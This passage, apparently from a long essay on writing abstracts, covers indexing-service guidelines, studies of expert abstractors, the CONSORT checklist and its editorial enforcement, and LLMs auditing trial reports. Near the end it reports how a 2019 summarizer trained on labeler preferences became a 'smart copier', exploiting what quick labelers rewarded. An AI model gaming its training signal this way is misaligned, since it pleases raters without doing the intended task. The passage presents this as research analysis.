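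### Whether there was a professional standard

Wheatley and Armstrong conclude that there were "currently no common standards" and very little agreement among the guidelines, but they warn that the survey was small. One could take this to mean that abstracting had no professional standard, only editors' preferences.

The best reply is that each service defined the task for its own readers. If welders and psychologists need different facts from the same article, identical instructions would have served one group badly. This explains fairly well why the instructions differed on what to include, as the pipe inspectors example shows.

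Different readers don't explain all the differences between the instructions. SOSIG and OMNI were both guides to websites for British universities, but SOSIG wanted its writers to avoid judgments and OMNI emphasized them. The reason may be that unreliable medical websites are more dangerous than unreliable sociology websites, but Wheatley and Armstrong don't report either service saying so. The disagreement about copying seems to reflect different ideas of plagiarism, not different readers. Cost affected length, because longer abstracts are more expensive to produce, store and print. SOSIG's abstracts were a single paragraph because the software allowed nothing else. Wheatley and Armstrong compared the abstracts from older printed indexes with those from the two kinds of web guide, and judged that the practices of all three "appear founded on habit not performance requirements".

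Besides issuing written guidelines, services controlled quality through training and review. Wheatley and Armstrong cite an industry survey from 1994–95 which found that formal training in indexing or abstracting often lasted three to six months. Supervisors then reviewed a new abstractor's work closely until they were happy with it. At one company, reviewers marked records that contained errors and praised well-written abstracts. A service with only two pages of guidelines could therefore have had a consistent standard, but an outsider could not have learned from those pages what a supervisor would reject.

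Detailed instructions can produce consistent work. *A Textual Abstracting Technique. A Preliminary Development and Evaluation Support* describes guidelines and a form for writing informative abstracts. Three abstractors used them on technical papers, and an expert judge rated the results 88% consistent, meaning that they contained identical information. The evidence is limited to one judge's rating of 13 subsections from six papers.

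Many instructions were too vague to have this effect. Gibson complains that advice such as "write concisely" gives abstractors a goal but no method for reaching it. The rules easiest to put into words, such as those on spelling and punctuation, were often not the ones that mattered most to the people who judged abstracts for Gibson's study.

A clear rule can still fail to suit readers. The manual for ERIC, an education database, advised cutting phrases such as "It was found that" to save space, and Binggeli likewise discourages "The paper reviews". But Gibson's judges tended to respond well to such phrases, which describe what the source does. They judged a small number of abstracts written by library students, so the finding may not hold for professional work. Still, it gives reason to doubt that the services always knew what their readers wanted, even when they wrote the rules with those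 readers in mind.

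## How expert abstractors worked and what readers preferred

The abstracting services' instructions described the finished abstract but gave little guidance on how to write one from an article. Supervisors taught this skill over months of practice. In the 1990s Brigitte Endres-Niggemeyer, an information scientist in Hannover, tried to find out how professionals did it by recording them at work. Gibson instead asked readers which abstracts they preferred and looked for features of the text that might explain their choices.

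### Six professionals thinking aloud

Endres-Niggemeyer asked six professionals, four Germans and two Americans, to think aloud while they prepared database records. They wrote abstracts and chose index terms and subject classes. Each person completed nine jobs, for a total of 54 (Endres-Niggemeyer and Wansorra, 2004, *Making Cognitive Summarization Agents Work In A Real-World Domain*). A single job could take up to 140 working steps (Endres-Niggemeyer and Neugebauer, 1998, *Professional summarizing*).

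A working step is a short stretch of work on one thing, such as a paragraph or a word. As Endres-Niggemeyer explains in *SimSum* (1997), pauses and interjections in the recordings marked where one step ended and the next began. The researchers explained each step by one or more "strategies", such as dropping anything the source has already stated or rejecting a document that falls outside the users' interests. They based these explanations on what the abstractor was reading, what the abstractor produced and already knew, and the notes and drafts.

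Explaining all the steps took 552 strategies.

| People who used the strategy | Number of strategies |
|---|---|
| All six | 83 |
| Five | 60 |
| Four | 62 |
| Three | 79 |
| Two | 101 |
| One | 167 |

All six experts shared 15% of the strategies, and 30% were used by only one person. The table counts kinds of strategy, not how often people used them, so these figures don't show that experts mostly work in private ways. A strategy that all six used every few minutes counts the same as one that somebody used once. Nine jobs may also have been too few for each person to use every strategy they knew. The total number of strategies also depends on how finely the researchers divided them.

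The six abstractors organized the whole job differently, but all worked step by step. Endres-Niggemeyer and Wansorra describe a general pattern. The abstractors used headings, catchwords and page layout to find promising passages, then read passages of about a paragraph very carefully and looked up what they didn't understand. They picked out pieces of about a sentence and mostly built the abstract by cutting and pasting these, seldom composing their own sentences. The result often needed only light retouching. In the American standard's terms, they were making an extract and turning it into an abstract, although some services advised against copying passages.

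The researchers also ran a control study with linguistics students, which supported the claim that educated amateurs and professionals share a core of methods. So some of what the recordings captured is probably careful reading rather than a skill specific to the profession.

### Working out what a paper is about

*How to Implement a Naturalistic Model of Abstracting* (Endres-Niggemeyer, 1995) examines four working steps in which one expert finds out what a paper is about and drafts the abstract's topic sentence. The standards require an abstract to state the paper's purpose, but the abstractor has to identify that purpose first.

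SimSum, a computer simulation of the experts' work, shows how this can happen. Each strategy is a small program, and the programs pass their results to one another. In one example, the programs work on the introduction to a study of heavy metals in forest trees. The introduction begins with the project the study belongs to, which is about metals that reach trees from the air and the ground. It then covers the project's aims, which include tracing how trees absorb the metals, and the choice of sites. It ends with the trees this study covers, in the polluted district of Stolberg.

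One program searches for phrases in which authors announce what they are doing, using a list of what each phrase usually introduces. For example, "This study forms part of the project" introduces the theme, and a statement that the researchers selected certain trees introduces the methods. The program marks the project's subject, its aims and the Stolberg trees as parts of the theme, and the choice of polluted sites as a method.

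A second program compares the marked statements with the theme as the abstractor understands it so far, which is that heavy metals pollute forest trees. The statement of the project's subject repeats the whole theme and adds that the pollution comes from both the air and the ground, so the program classes it as an elaboration and attaches it to the theme. At this point, an abstractor could draft a topic sentence such as "The study traces heavy metals from the air and the ground in forest trees."

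A manual could state both strategies directly: look for the places where the author announces the topic, and keep whatever adds to it. But the researchers had translated the introduction into logical statements by hand, and the program that was supposed to understand the text only fetched them. Endres-Niggemeyer acknowledges this and presents SimSum as a small demonstration, limited to 20 working steps. It shows that explicit rules can select the right statements once a person has understood the text.

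Endres-Niggemeyer and Wansorra then tried a program that read texts itself, for physicians who perform bone marrow transplants. It used a store of about 4,500 medical concepts and 4,800 statements relating them. Like the human experts, it discarded passages unrelated to the question and statements that repeated earlier ones. It also discarded any sentence it could not match to its store, treating it as irrelevant, whereas the professionals looked up what they did not understand. A result that contradicts earlier theories is among the most likely to go unmatched, even though the American standard would put it first.

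### A method in stages

Abstractors could also learn a procedure from textbooks. One of the best known is *The Art of Abstracting* (1982) by Edward Cremmins, who later chaired the committee that revised the American standard. Cremmins divides the work into four approximate stages. The abstractor first identifies the type of document and the kind of abstract it needs, and then looks for relevant information, using headings, topic sentences and cue words much as Endres-Niggemeyer's experts did. In the third stage, the abstractor extracts, organizes and condenses that information into a rough abstract, which is edited in the fourth.

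The standard lists what belongs in the abstract, but abstractors must use their own skill to find it. The book suggests where to look and in what order to work.

Gibson criticized an older procedure from Esso Research, the oil company's research arm, for not explaining how to put the chosen content into words. Its first five steps tell the abstractor to read the introduction if the subject is unfamiliar, check the author's abstract, review the conclusions, scan the rest of the text, and make notes and underline along the way. The sixth step is to write the abstract.

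### What readers preferred

Gibson's 1992 thesis was partly an attempt to find out what British Telecom's abstracting software should aim for. In late 1988, 29 second-year library students at Brighton Polytechnic wrote 42 abstracts of eight texts, four of general interest and four from library and information science. The students had a handout of guidelines that a lecturer had adapted from procedures at Britain's Department of the Environment. Several students abstracted each text, so Gibson could compare differently written abstracts of the same text.

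Eight British Telecom library staff ranked the abstracts of each specialist text by how helpful they were, and gave reasons. Six other people ranked those of the general texts. The table shows how closely the judges agreed about each text, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

| Source text | Abstracts | Judges | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article on librarians' personalities | 5 | 8 | 0.597 |
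| Information science textbook, chapter 1 | 4 | 8 | 0.531 |
| Article on nature and nurture | 6 | 6 | 0.457 |
| Article on cocaine economies | 7 | 6 | 0.405 |
| Article on libraries in Tanzania | 5 | 8 | 0.241 |
| Article on the brain drain | 6 | 6 | 0.159 |
| Article on erosion | 6 | 6 | 0.137 |
| Information science textbook, chapter 2 | 3 | 8 | 0.109 |

Judges who ranked at random would average about 0.125 in a group of eight and 0.167 in a group of six. For the last three texts in the table, the judges agreed no more than chance would predict. The highest figure, for the personality article, depends heavily on one 651-word abstract that all eight judges ranked last and thought too long. Gibson's figures imply that agreement about the other four abstracts was only about 0.19.

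Gibson sorted the judges' reasons into categories based on their own words, and checked the categories with two colleagues. For the specialist texts, the judges commented most often on how easy an abstract was to read and whether it flowed. Content came next with 64 comments, followed by length with 44 and structure with 35. Punctuation came up three times. Gibson cautions that the reasons people mention most often aren't necessarily the ones that matter most to them.

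Sometimes the judges objected to faults that a written rule would have prevented. One student's abstract of the Tanzania article includes the incomplete sentence "Need for valid measures of performance essential for monitoring progress of services." Under the American standard, abstracts should be written in complete sentences. One judge called this abstract incoherent, and another complained that it was jerky and didn't flow.

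The judges were less able to detect omissions because they ranked the abstracts without seeing the source texts. One wrote that the shortest abstract of the second textbook chapter "gives the impression of leaving out information that might be useful", but had no way to check. The judges' approval is evidence that an abstract seemed helpful, but it can't establish whether the abstract was accurate or covered the right things.

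### Testing the features of the text

Gibson then tested whether measurable features of the 17 specialist abstracts matched the judges' rankings. One was lexical density, roughly the share of words that carry content, unlike "the" and "of". Gibson predicted that readers would prefer denser abstracts, since a good abstract should pack in a lot of information. The prediction failed for all four texts. The better-liked abstracts tended to be less dense, and judges often described them as clear. Gibson suggests that dense abstracts contain more information but are harder to take in. An abstractor who follows the usual advice to be concise and informative could therefore produce something that readers like less.

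Gibson also counted how clauses combined into longer sentences. Manuals generally favor simple sentences, but the judges preferred the more complex abstracts for two of the four texts and weakly preferred them for the other two.

The judges' preferences for how clauses began depended on the source text. A clause can open with the subject matter ("Libraries in Tanzania"), the people involved ("The author"), or the source itself ("The article"). For the Tanzania article, the judges preferred abstracts that opened more clauses with the subject matter, but this preference did not appear for the other three texts. One of the Brighton lecturers had told the class to cut repeated phrases such as "within the chapter". Gibson predicted that readers would prefer fewer openings of this kind, which held for the Tanzania article but not for the textbook's first chapter. Gibson's explanation is that readers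 expected plain information about Tanzania but accepted a description of the source for the other texts. If so, a general ban on "The article" would suit only some abstracts.

These results are suggestive at best, and Gibson calls the whole thesis a pilot. Three abstracts of a text can be ranked in six ways, so a feature has a one in six chance of matching the judges' order exactly by luck. Gibson tested 18 predictions about clause openings alone, each on four texts, so some were bound to succeed or fail by chance.

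The thesis is also only an indirect test of whether readers approve of abstracts that follow the rules. Gibson didn't score how closely each abstract followed the handout, and one lecturer remarked in class that many students hadn't looked at it in much detail. The most relevant analysis would have been of structure, such as whether an abstract contains elements like purpose and results, and in what order. Gibson tried this on two abstracts of the personality article but gave up because too many decisions rested on the analyst's intuition. So the thesis gives some reason to distrust common advice about style, but doesn't show whether readers prefer abstracts that contain the standard's required elements.

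### Whether the skill can be written down

Written rules may be of limited help because expertise is tacit, meaning that skilled people know how to do things they can't fully put into words. If so, a longer manual would not help much. Gibson has some evidence for this. An experienced lecturer gave detailed advice about choosing and ordering content for four kinds of article. For example, an abstract of a theoretical article should start with the hypothesis, and an abstract of a survey of other people's work should be organized by topic rather than source by source. But the lecturer said little about wording beyond cutting unnecessary terms and following the rules on tense, and explained flow least of all, although the judges mentioned it most.

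Endres-Niggemeyer's 552 strategies are limited evidence against this view. They put a great deal of skill into words, some of it precisely enough for a program, but thinking aloud can reveal only what people notice themselves doing. An abstractor may not mention a move they have made ten thousand times, and it may leave no trace in the notes or drafts. The method is therefore good at collecting the part of a skill that people can express, but it can't measure how much is left over. Having to talk may also make people work more deliberately than usual.

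The researchers, rather than the abstractors, named the strategies. They interpreted the recordings using an existing theory of reading, in which readers gradually build up a text's overall theme. Someone with a different theory might have divided the same recordings into different strategies.

The other explanation is that rules specify what an abstract must contain, and abstractors use their expertise to decide how to produce it. A manual can require the conclusions without explaining how to find them, and it doesn't matter whether an abstractor starts from the first page or the last. If so, the 167 individual strategies would not be a problem. This explanation also fits the Welding Institute's rule that an abstract must name the type of steel, which anyone who can recognize the steel can follow.

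This second explanation is more convincing for choosing content, but some rules, such as the standard's priority among results, set a goal that only an expert can recognize. Novices struggle with these rules mostly because they lack knowledge of the field. That knowledge isn't strongly tacit, since much of it is in textbooks, but the abstracting manual doesn't include it. Endres-Niggemeyer's programs also needed this knowledge, so the researchers had to supply it by hand.

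Wording is more likely to be a tacit skill. Abstractors can improve at it through practice and correction, as labelers can at judging summaries, without being able to state a rule. But Gibson's judges disagreed so much that some of what looks like a standard no one can put into words may be several different tastes.

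## A checklist for trial abstracts, with and without enforcement

The abstracting services left little evidence about whether their instructions changed what people wrote. Medicine offers a better test. In January 2008, researchers published a checklist for clinical trial abstracts, and some leading journals made authors follow it while others did not.

The checklist is for abstracts of randomized controlled trials, in which researchers assign participants to treatments by chance and then compare the groups. Health professionals sometimes have access only to a trial's abstract and may base treatment decisions on it, so an omission can affect patients.

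### From headings to a checklist

Structured abstracts, which have labeled headings, came first. A working group on the critical appraisal of medical literature recommended them in 1987, and many journals adopted them, though the headings varied. Headings make it hard to leave out a whole element, because the author has to put something under each one. But an author can still report only the one comparison that came out well under "Results".

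*CONSORT for Reporting Randomized Controlled Trials in Journal and Conference Abstracts* (Hopewell, Clarke and colleagues, 2008) specified what should go under the headings. Its checklist extends CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a list of what a full trial report should contain. CONSORT, which dates from 1996, had given only limited guidance on abstracts.

The group drew up 27 candidate items from existing guidelines and a study of published abstracts. They invited 109 people interested in trial reporting or abstracts to rate the importance of each item over three rounds. In the first round 63 people responded, of whom 40% were specialists in research methods, 22% health professionals and 13% journal editors. Then 26 people met to discuss which items to keep. The paper gives a reason for every item, with evidence where there is any, and a supplement contains the survey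 results. This makes the checklist easier to audit than the American standard for abstracts, whose readers can't learn why the committee kept a disputed rule.

### What each omission hides

The list has 17 items. Some, such as the objective and the conclusions, are also in the general standards. The table shows the items that go furthest beyond those standards.

| Item | What the abstract should state | Risk to the reader if it is missing |
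|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | The outcome the researchers chose in advance as most important, and when they measured it | Mistaking a lucky secondary result for the main finding |
| Randomization | How the researchers assigned participants to groups | Trusting a trial in which staff could influence who got which treatment |
| Blinding | Who did not know which treatment each participant received | Mistaking people's expectations for an effect of the treatment |
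| Numbers | How many participants each group had, and how many the researchers analyzed | Overlooking people who dropped out of the analysis |
| Main result | The result in each group, the size of the difference and its precision | Confusing a large effect with a small one, or a firm estimate with a shaky one |
| Harms | Important side effects, or a statement that there were none | Weighing only the benefits |
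| Funding | Who paid for the trial | Making no allowance for a sponsor's interests |

Readers of a randomized trial's abstract need to know whether upcoming assignments were concealed from the doctors enrolling patients. A doctor who knows that the next patient will get the new drug could hold back a very sick patient until the next place in the placebo group, making the drug group healthier from the start. Trials that conceal the assignments poorly tend to report exaggerated effects. Sealed opaque envelopes or a central office can keep the assignments hidden, but only nine of 494 abstracts from oncology conferences in 1992 and 2002 mentioned any method of concealment.

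The checklist's example of a well-reported result comes from a trial in Senegal of a program to help tuberculosis patients keep to their treatment. Treatment succeeded for 682 of 778 patients in the program (88%) and 563 of 744 patients outside it (76%). The adjusted risk ratio was 1.18, so success was 18% more likely in the program. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.03 to 1.34, so the data fit an improvement of anywhere from 3% to 34%. An abstract that reported only that the program "significantly improved" treatment would be accurate, but a health ministry could not tell from it whether the program was worth its cost.

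For harms, the example is a trial of topiramate for alcohol dependence. About 51% of the people taking the drug had tingling or numbness, compared with 11% of those taking a placebo. If a trial finds no important harms, the abstract should state that. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether there were none or the authors left them out.

Funding is on the list because sponsors' interests are associated with trial results. The 2008 paper cites a review in which studies funded by drug companies had four times the odds of favoring the sponsor. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites a later review in which industry-funded studies were 34% more likely to reach favorable conclusions. The two figures are different kinds of ratio, so the lower one doesn't show that the problem has shrunk.

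All of this fits into 250 to 300 words, according to the 2008 group, which is close to the American standard's limit of 250.

The 2025 revision of CONSORT keeps nearly all of these items for journal abstracts. Authors should now report harms for each group separately and state the trial's framework, for example whether it was meant to show that a treatment is better than another or only no worse. The revision also warns against "spin", a distorted presentation of the results, and tells authors not to select only the statistically significant secondary outcomes. An abstract can contain every item and still have spin, so a checker would need the full article to detect it. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* asks editors to update their instructions to authors, but authors may not follow them.

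### What happened when editors insisted

In *Effect of editors’ implementation of CONSORT guidelines on the reporting of abstracts* (2012), Hopewell, Ravaud and colleagues studied five leading general medical journals that had treated the 2008 checklist differently.

| Journals | Checklist in the instructions to authors | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *Lancet* | Yes | Editors emailed authors to revise the abstract, or changed it themselves |
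| *BMJ* | Yes | None |
| *JAMA*, *New England Journal of Medicine* | No | None |

The researchers sampled up to 60 trial reports per journal per year from 2006 to 2009, 955 in total. They scored each abstract on the nine items that fewer than half of the abstracts had reported in 2006. These included the method of randomization, the numbers in each group, the main result with its effect size, harms and funding.

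Hopewell and colleagues used an interrupted time series because abstracts were already improving before 2008, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the checklist's effect. They fitted a straight line to the monthly averages for the 25 months before the checklist took effect and estimated whether the line jumped afterward and whether its slope changed. They left out February to April 2008 to give the journals time to adopt the checklist.

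At the two enforcing journals, the average abstract reported 1.52 of the nine items in January 2006 and 2.56 just before the change. The average then jumped by 1.50 items. By December 2009, 23 months after the checklist's publication, it had reached 5.41, 53% higher than the roughly 3.5 predicted by the earlier trend. Of the 2.85-item rise after the change, an increase of about one item would probably have happened anyway, and 1.5 came from the jump. The remaining 0.4 came from a slightly steeper slope, which could easily be due to chance.

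The enforcing journals made especially large gains on the five rarest items, which include funding and the concealment of assignments. On average, their abstracts reported 0.42 of these five items just before the checklist and 2.91 at the end of 2009.

At the other three journals, neither the level nor the slope changed significantly, even though one of them, the *BMJ*, had put the checklist in its instructions. Across all five journals, the jump on the nine items was 0.30 and not statistically significant. A study that ignored editorial policy might have concluded that the checklist made little difference.

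The main weakness is that the editors chose whether to enforce the checklist. The *Annals* and the *Lancet* may also have been tightening their abstracts in other ways, which is hard to rule out with only two enforcing journals. All five journals were well resourced, so the same policy might achieve less at a small journal.

The scoring could have been biased too. Two people divided the abstracts between them, and they could tell from the house styles which journal each one came from. Both belonged to the CONSORT Group, and Hopewell was the lead author of the checklist. The bias was probably limited, since items such as whether an abstract names a funder leave little room for judgment. The study's abstract says that two authors "extracted data independently", which could suggest that both scored every abstract, and only the methods section makes clear that they split the work.

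The score also weights all nine items equally and does not measure whether readers understood the trials better. Still, this is fairly good evidence that editors can get missing information into abstracts by asking for it at the right moment, and sending an email takes little effort.

### Endorsement and professional writers

Song, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing reporting quality of randomized controlled trial abstracts in psychiatry*, scored 285 abstracts from 2005–2007 and 214 from 2012–2014 on 18 items based on the CONSORT checklist for abstracts. The average score rose from 38.4% to 45.4%. In the later period, abstracts averaged 45.9% in journals that endorsed CONSORT and 45.4% in journals that didn't.

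The average conceals large differences between items.

| Item | 2005–2007 | 2012–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | 9.1% | 50.5% |
| Effect size and precision | 10.2% | 27.1% |
| Harms | 44.2% | 33.6% |
| Funding | 0% | 3.3% |
| Method of randomization | 0% | 1.9% |
| Concealment of assignments | 0% | 0% |

Reporting of registration may have improved so much because of a different rule. Since 2005, a committee of leading medical editors has refused to consider trials that were not registered before they enrolled patients, so authors had a registration number to report. Reporting of harms may have fallen partly because drug trials made up 65% of the first sample but only 52% of the second, and authors may be less likely to look for side effects of talking therapies.

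Song and colleagues recorded whether journals endorsed CONSORT, but not whether editors enforced it. An endorsing journal in their review could be like the *BMJ* in the 2012 study, where endorsement alone made no significant difference, so their finding agrees with that study. The overall improvement of seven percentage points doesn't contradict the 2012 study either, because they compared two periods without estimating the trend between them. Their comparison between journals is also imprecise, since only 34 of the later abstracts came from journals that did not endorse CONSORT.

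Scores remained low elsewhere. *Reporting Quality of the Abstracts for Randomized Controlled Trials in Pediatric Dentistry* covers 200 abstracts from 2016 to 2021. Of these, 2% described randomization adequately and 4% described harms adequately.

Abstracts prepared with professional help scored no higher in one study, which is some evidence against the idea that authors omit items because they lack the skill to fit everything in. In *Professional medical writing support and the reporting quality of randomized controlled trial abstracts*, Mills, Sheard and colleagues (2017) reanalyzed 463 trial reports from 2011 to 2014, from the same five journals that Hopewell's group had studied. Professional medical writers had worked on 66 of them. The abstracts of those 66 contained 64.3% of the checklist items on average, compared with 66.5% for the rest, a difference well within chance. They were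 more likely to report harms and funding, but less likely to describe the setting of the trial.

The comparison does not isolate the writers' skill. Companies fund most of the trials that use medical writers, and their internal reviews could explain why harms appeared more often. Journal editors also work on abstracts, which may reduce differences between the submitted manuscripts. Some of the researchers worked for companies that provide medical writing, so they had no obvious reason to play down its benefits.

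These results don't conflict, because Mills and colleagues compared writers and the 2012 study compared editorial policies. A professional writer may know the checklist well and still use the available words for something else if no editor objects.

### Language models as checklist auditors

Enforcement requires somebody to check each abstract, and language models could reduce that work. Most items are clear enough for people to apply consistently. *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (Laï-king and Paroubek, 2025) lists how well human assessors had agreed in a review of trials on preventing depression in young people. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement was 1.00 on the registration number, 0.94 on the main result and 0.88 on funding. It was lower on the method of randomization (0.49) and the trial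 design (0.38).

Laï-king and Paroubek turned each checklist item into a yes-or-no question and asked models from 2024 and earlier to answer the questions for 139 abstracts. The best combination of model and prompt answered 85% correctly. Most of the errors the researchers sampled came from misunderstanding the question. Some of the criteria were vague enough that a human could have misread them too.

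*Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a harder task. The models received the full text of 150 trial reports and the 37-item CONSORT list for full reports, and had to classify each item as reported, not adequately reported or not applicable. The researchers compared the answers with experts' judgments using the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the items in a category and is usually right when it puts an item there.

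The best F1 score was 0.887 for reported items but only 0.385 for items that were missing or inadequate. The experts classed about 70% of the items as reported, so a program that marked everything as reported would already score about 0.82 on the reported items.

The researchers' instructions may have made the models look worse. They told each model to list only the missing and inapplicable items, then counted every other item as reported, including any the model had overlooked.

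The models' most common systematic error was to class missing information as "not applicable". For example, under CONSORT, trial reports should describe important changes to the methods after the trial began. When a report mentioned no changes, the models tended to class this item as "not applicable". He and colleagues consider this wrong because the omission is a failure to report.

Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, interpreted the same kind of omission in the opposite way. They used GPT-4o mini to audit 21,041 trial reports, one item at a time. On a sample of 70 reports, reviewers judged 81% of its decisions correct and another 10% partly correct. One of the model's main errors, in the team's view, was marking changes as unreported when none had happened, so they dropped four items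 from the analysis, including changes to methods and early stopping.

So the two teams disagreed about the right answer, and a better model would not resolve that disagreement. The item doesn't specify what authors should do if nothing changed. The 2008 checklist for abstracts avoids this problem for harms by requiring authors to say so when there were none.

Newer models have not removed the disagreement. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston, September 2026) reported that three models scored the same 20 trials very differently. The average score was 80.8% from GPT-4o, 64.4% from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 54.7% from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest of the three. The models differed most on whether a report explained why the trial had ended or stopped, and almost always agreed on whether it gave the background and objectives. No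 human experts scored the trials, so the strictest model was not necessarily the most accurate. A journal that required a score of 90% would have passed five trials with GPT-4o and none with either of the others.

Abiola, Nepogodiev and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline*, found moderate to good agreement (0.71, where 1 is perfect) between GPT-4o's and two experts' scores for 20 surgical trial abstracts. Beforehand, they had replaced yes-or-no answers with graded points and refined the scoring instructions on five other abstracts. The model then scored 651 published abstracts, which averaged 9 out of 25 points.

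### Why absence is harder to detect

A checker who knows what to look for can confirm that an abstract names its funder by finding one sentence, but to confirm that the funder is missing, they have to read the whole abstract and rule out every other way it could be worded.

Language models seem to have a further difficulty in noticing omissions. A mechanism called attention lets a model draw on the relevant words in a text, but it can't draw on words that have been deleted. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could identify what somebody had removed from a document. They performed poorly, but did substantially better when the researchers marked each deletion with a placeholder. This supports the explanation based on attention, though a placeholder would make the task easier for almost any reader.

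The problem also affects LLM judges. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made 500 pairs of clinical notes, each an accurate note and a copy with one error. The judges read the transcript of the consultation and scored both notes. When the error was an added or altered fact, they gave the flawed note a lower score 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the judge's design. When the error was an omission, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness may be specific to models.

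Rewording the question, taking votes and automatically optimizing the prompt for the same kind of judge did not solve the problem. Having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one helped more. Even so, the most sensitive version flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%. The lead author works for a company that evaluates AI systems and so has an interest in the problem, but the team has released the notes and judgments for others to check.

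The checklist for trial abstracts partly helps by replacing "Is anything missing?" with specific questions. But its questions are about kinds of information, so an abstract that mentions headaches and leaves out three deaths would still satisfy the question about harms. To catch the omission, an auditor would have to list the harms in the full article and look for each one in the abstract. Laï-king and Paroubek gave their models only the abstracts, so even a model with a perfect score on their test would not have detected the missing deaths.

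## A summarizer trained on human preferences

An editor who enforces the checklist for trial abstracts can tell an author exactly which item is missing. In 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI tried to get good summaries from a model by training it on people's choices between summaries instead of giving it a checklist. The 2019 attempt partly failed because the researchers and the people choosing had different ideas of a good summary. In 2020, they wrote longer instructions and put a lot of work into training people to apply them.

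### The smart copiers

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had it summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Freelancers working for Scale AI saw four summaries of each text and picked the best. The researchers collected up to 60,000 choices for each kind of text and kept retraining the reward model as the summarizer improved.

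The freelancers' instructions were only a few lines long. A good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. A bad one included information that wasn't in the text. The researchers also gave Scale about 100 comparisons that they had judged themselves.

| Summaries from the trained model | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
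| Beat the first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |
| Copied whole sentences from the text | 71% | 98% |
| Were accurate, out of 30 that the researchers checked | 26 | 29 |

The model had become what Ziegler and colleagues call a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences but was selective about which ones. It began its summary with the first three words of the Reddit post 28% of the time, but almost never did so when the post opened with a word like "hi" or "okay".

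Copying had an advantage in accuracy. A model trained to imitate human-written summaries paraphrased more, but only eight of its 30 Reddit summaries were accurate. The freelancers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none about copying, so copying was the safest way to please them.

Ziegler and colleagues doubted that this explained everything, because the freelancers also strongly preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. They concluded that the freelancers were not judging the quality the researchers had in mind. A freelancer can check very quickly whether a summary copies the text, so those who mostly checked for copying could work fast. On Reddit posts, two researchers picked the same summary out of four 61% of the time, but a researcher and a freelancer did so only 38% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. (The main text gives the second figure as 46%, which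 in the appendix is the rate for two freelancers.)

Part of this evidence later looked weaker. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues found that their own, better-trained labelers also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the published summary. They examined 20 cases where the preference was especially strong. Thirteen of the published summaries left out a key point, often because the writer had assumed readers would see the headline, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. The labelers were right to mark these down, so the freelancers of 2019 may have been right about many of the news summaries too.

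The mismatch seems to have been real on Reddit. The freelancers preferred a post's first three sentences to the poster's own summary 97% of the time. The 2020 labelers gave low ratings to summaries that copied a post's opening, but by then the researchers had also removed some of the worst human-written summaries.

### Training the labelers

For the new project, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, however many summaries they judged. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few labelers. Then they wrote instructions for the rest. A good summary, according to these, has the essence of the original, and labelers should consider six things:

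- **Essence:** whether the summary represents the post well.
- **Clarity:** whether it expresses ideas clearly.
- **Accuracy:** whether it contains the same information as the post.
- **Purpose:** whether it serves the same purpose as the post.
- **Concise:** whether it is short and to the point.
- **Style:** whether it is written in the same style as the post.

Labelers were to give more weight to the items near the top. Beyond that, "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions", and labelers would learn to do it "through practice and feedback on our website". Abstracting services had similarly relied on practice, with supervisors correcting new abstractors for months.

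New labelers judged a shared set of summaries, and for some they were immediately shown which one the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the labelers who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. In the main task, labelers first read each summary without the post and wrote down what they took it to mean, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post might miss. Then they read the post and compared the summaries, rating their confidence on a nine-point scale. They could ask questions in a shared chat room or on video calls. The researchers dismissed the labelers who performed worst.

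Conference reviewers of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) disagreed about the value of this work with labelers. One praised the thought put into training the annotators. Another wrote that a close relationship with labelers "cannot be a good contribution". I think the first reviewer was closer to the truth, since the method for training the model had changed little since 2019. But the largest model was also nearly nine times the size of the 2019 model, so we can't tell from comparing the two projects how much the labelers' training contributed.

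The training brought labelers' judgments into line with the researchers'. On pairs of summaries from one of the smaller models, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers kept labelers partly for agreeing with them, so the 77% is not evidence that the researchers' idea of a good summary was right. When the researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement with each other rose to about 95%, so they could apparently settle most disagreements by giving reasons or deferring to a colleague.

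The researchers also checked for labeler drift, a gradual change in the criteria that labelers apply. Most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from one fixed model. A shift in the labelers' preference between the two would probably have meant that their criteria had changed, but the preference stayed roughly constant.

Some comparisons remained hard. In one post, a person planning a wedding dreads shopping for a dress without a mother to help, and worries about the bridal party. Summary A mentions doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party. Summary B mentions only the fear of crying and offending the future mother-in-law. The researchers considered B accurate but too narrow, and A inaccurate because the poster never explicitly expresses doubts about trying on dresses. Four labelers chose A and three chose B. The American standard for abstracts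 forbids claims that aren't in the document, so it would rule out A. The labelers' instructions rank essence above accuracy, which favors A, but they don't specify how much accuracy to give up for essence.

### From choices to a score

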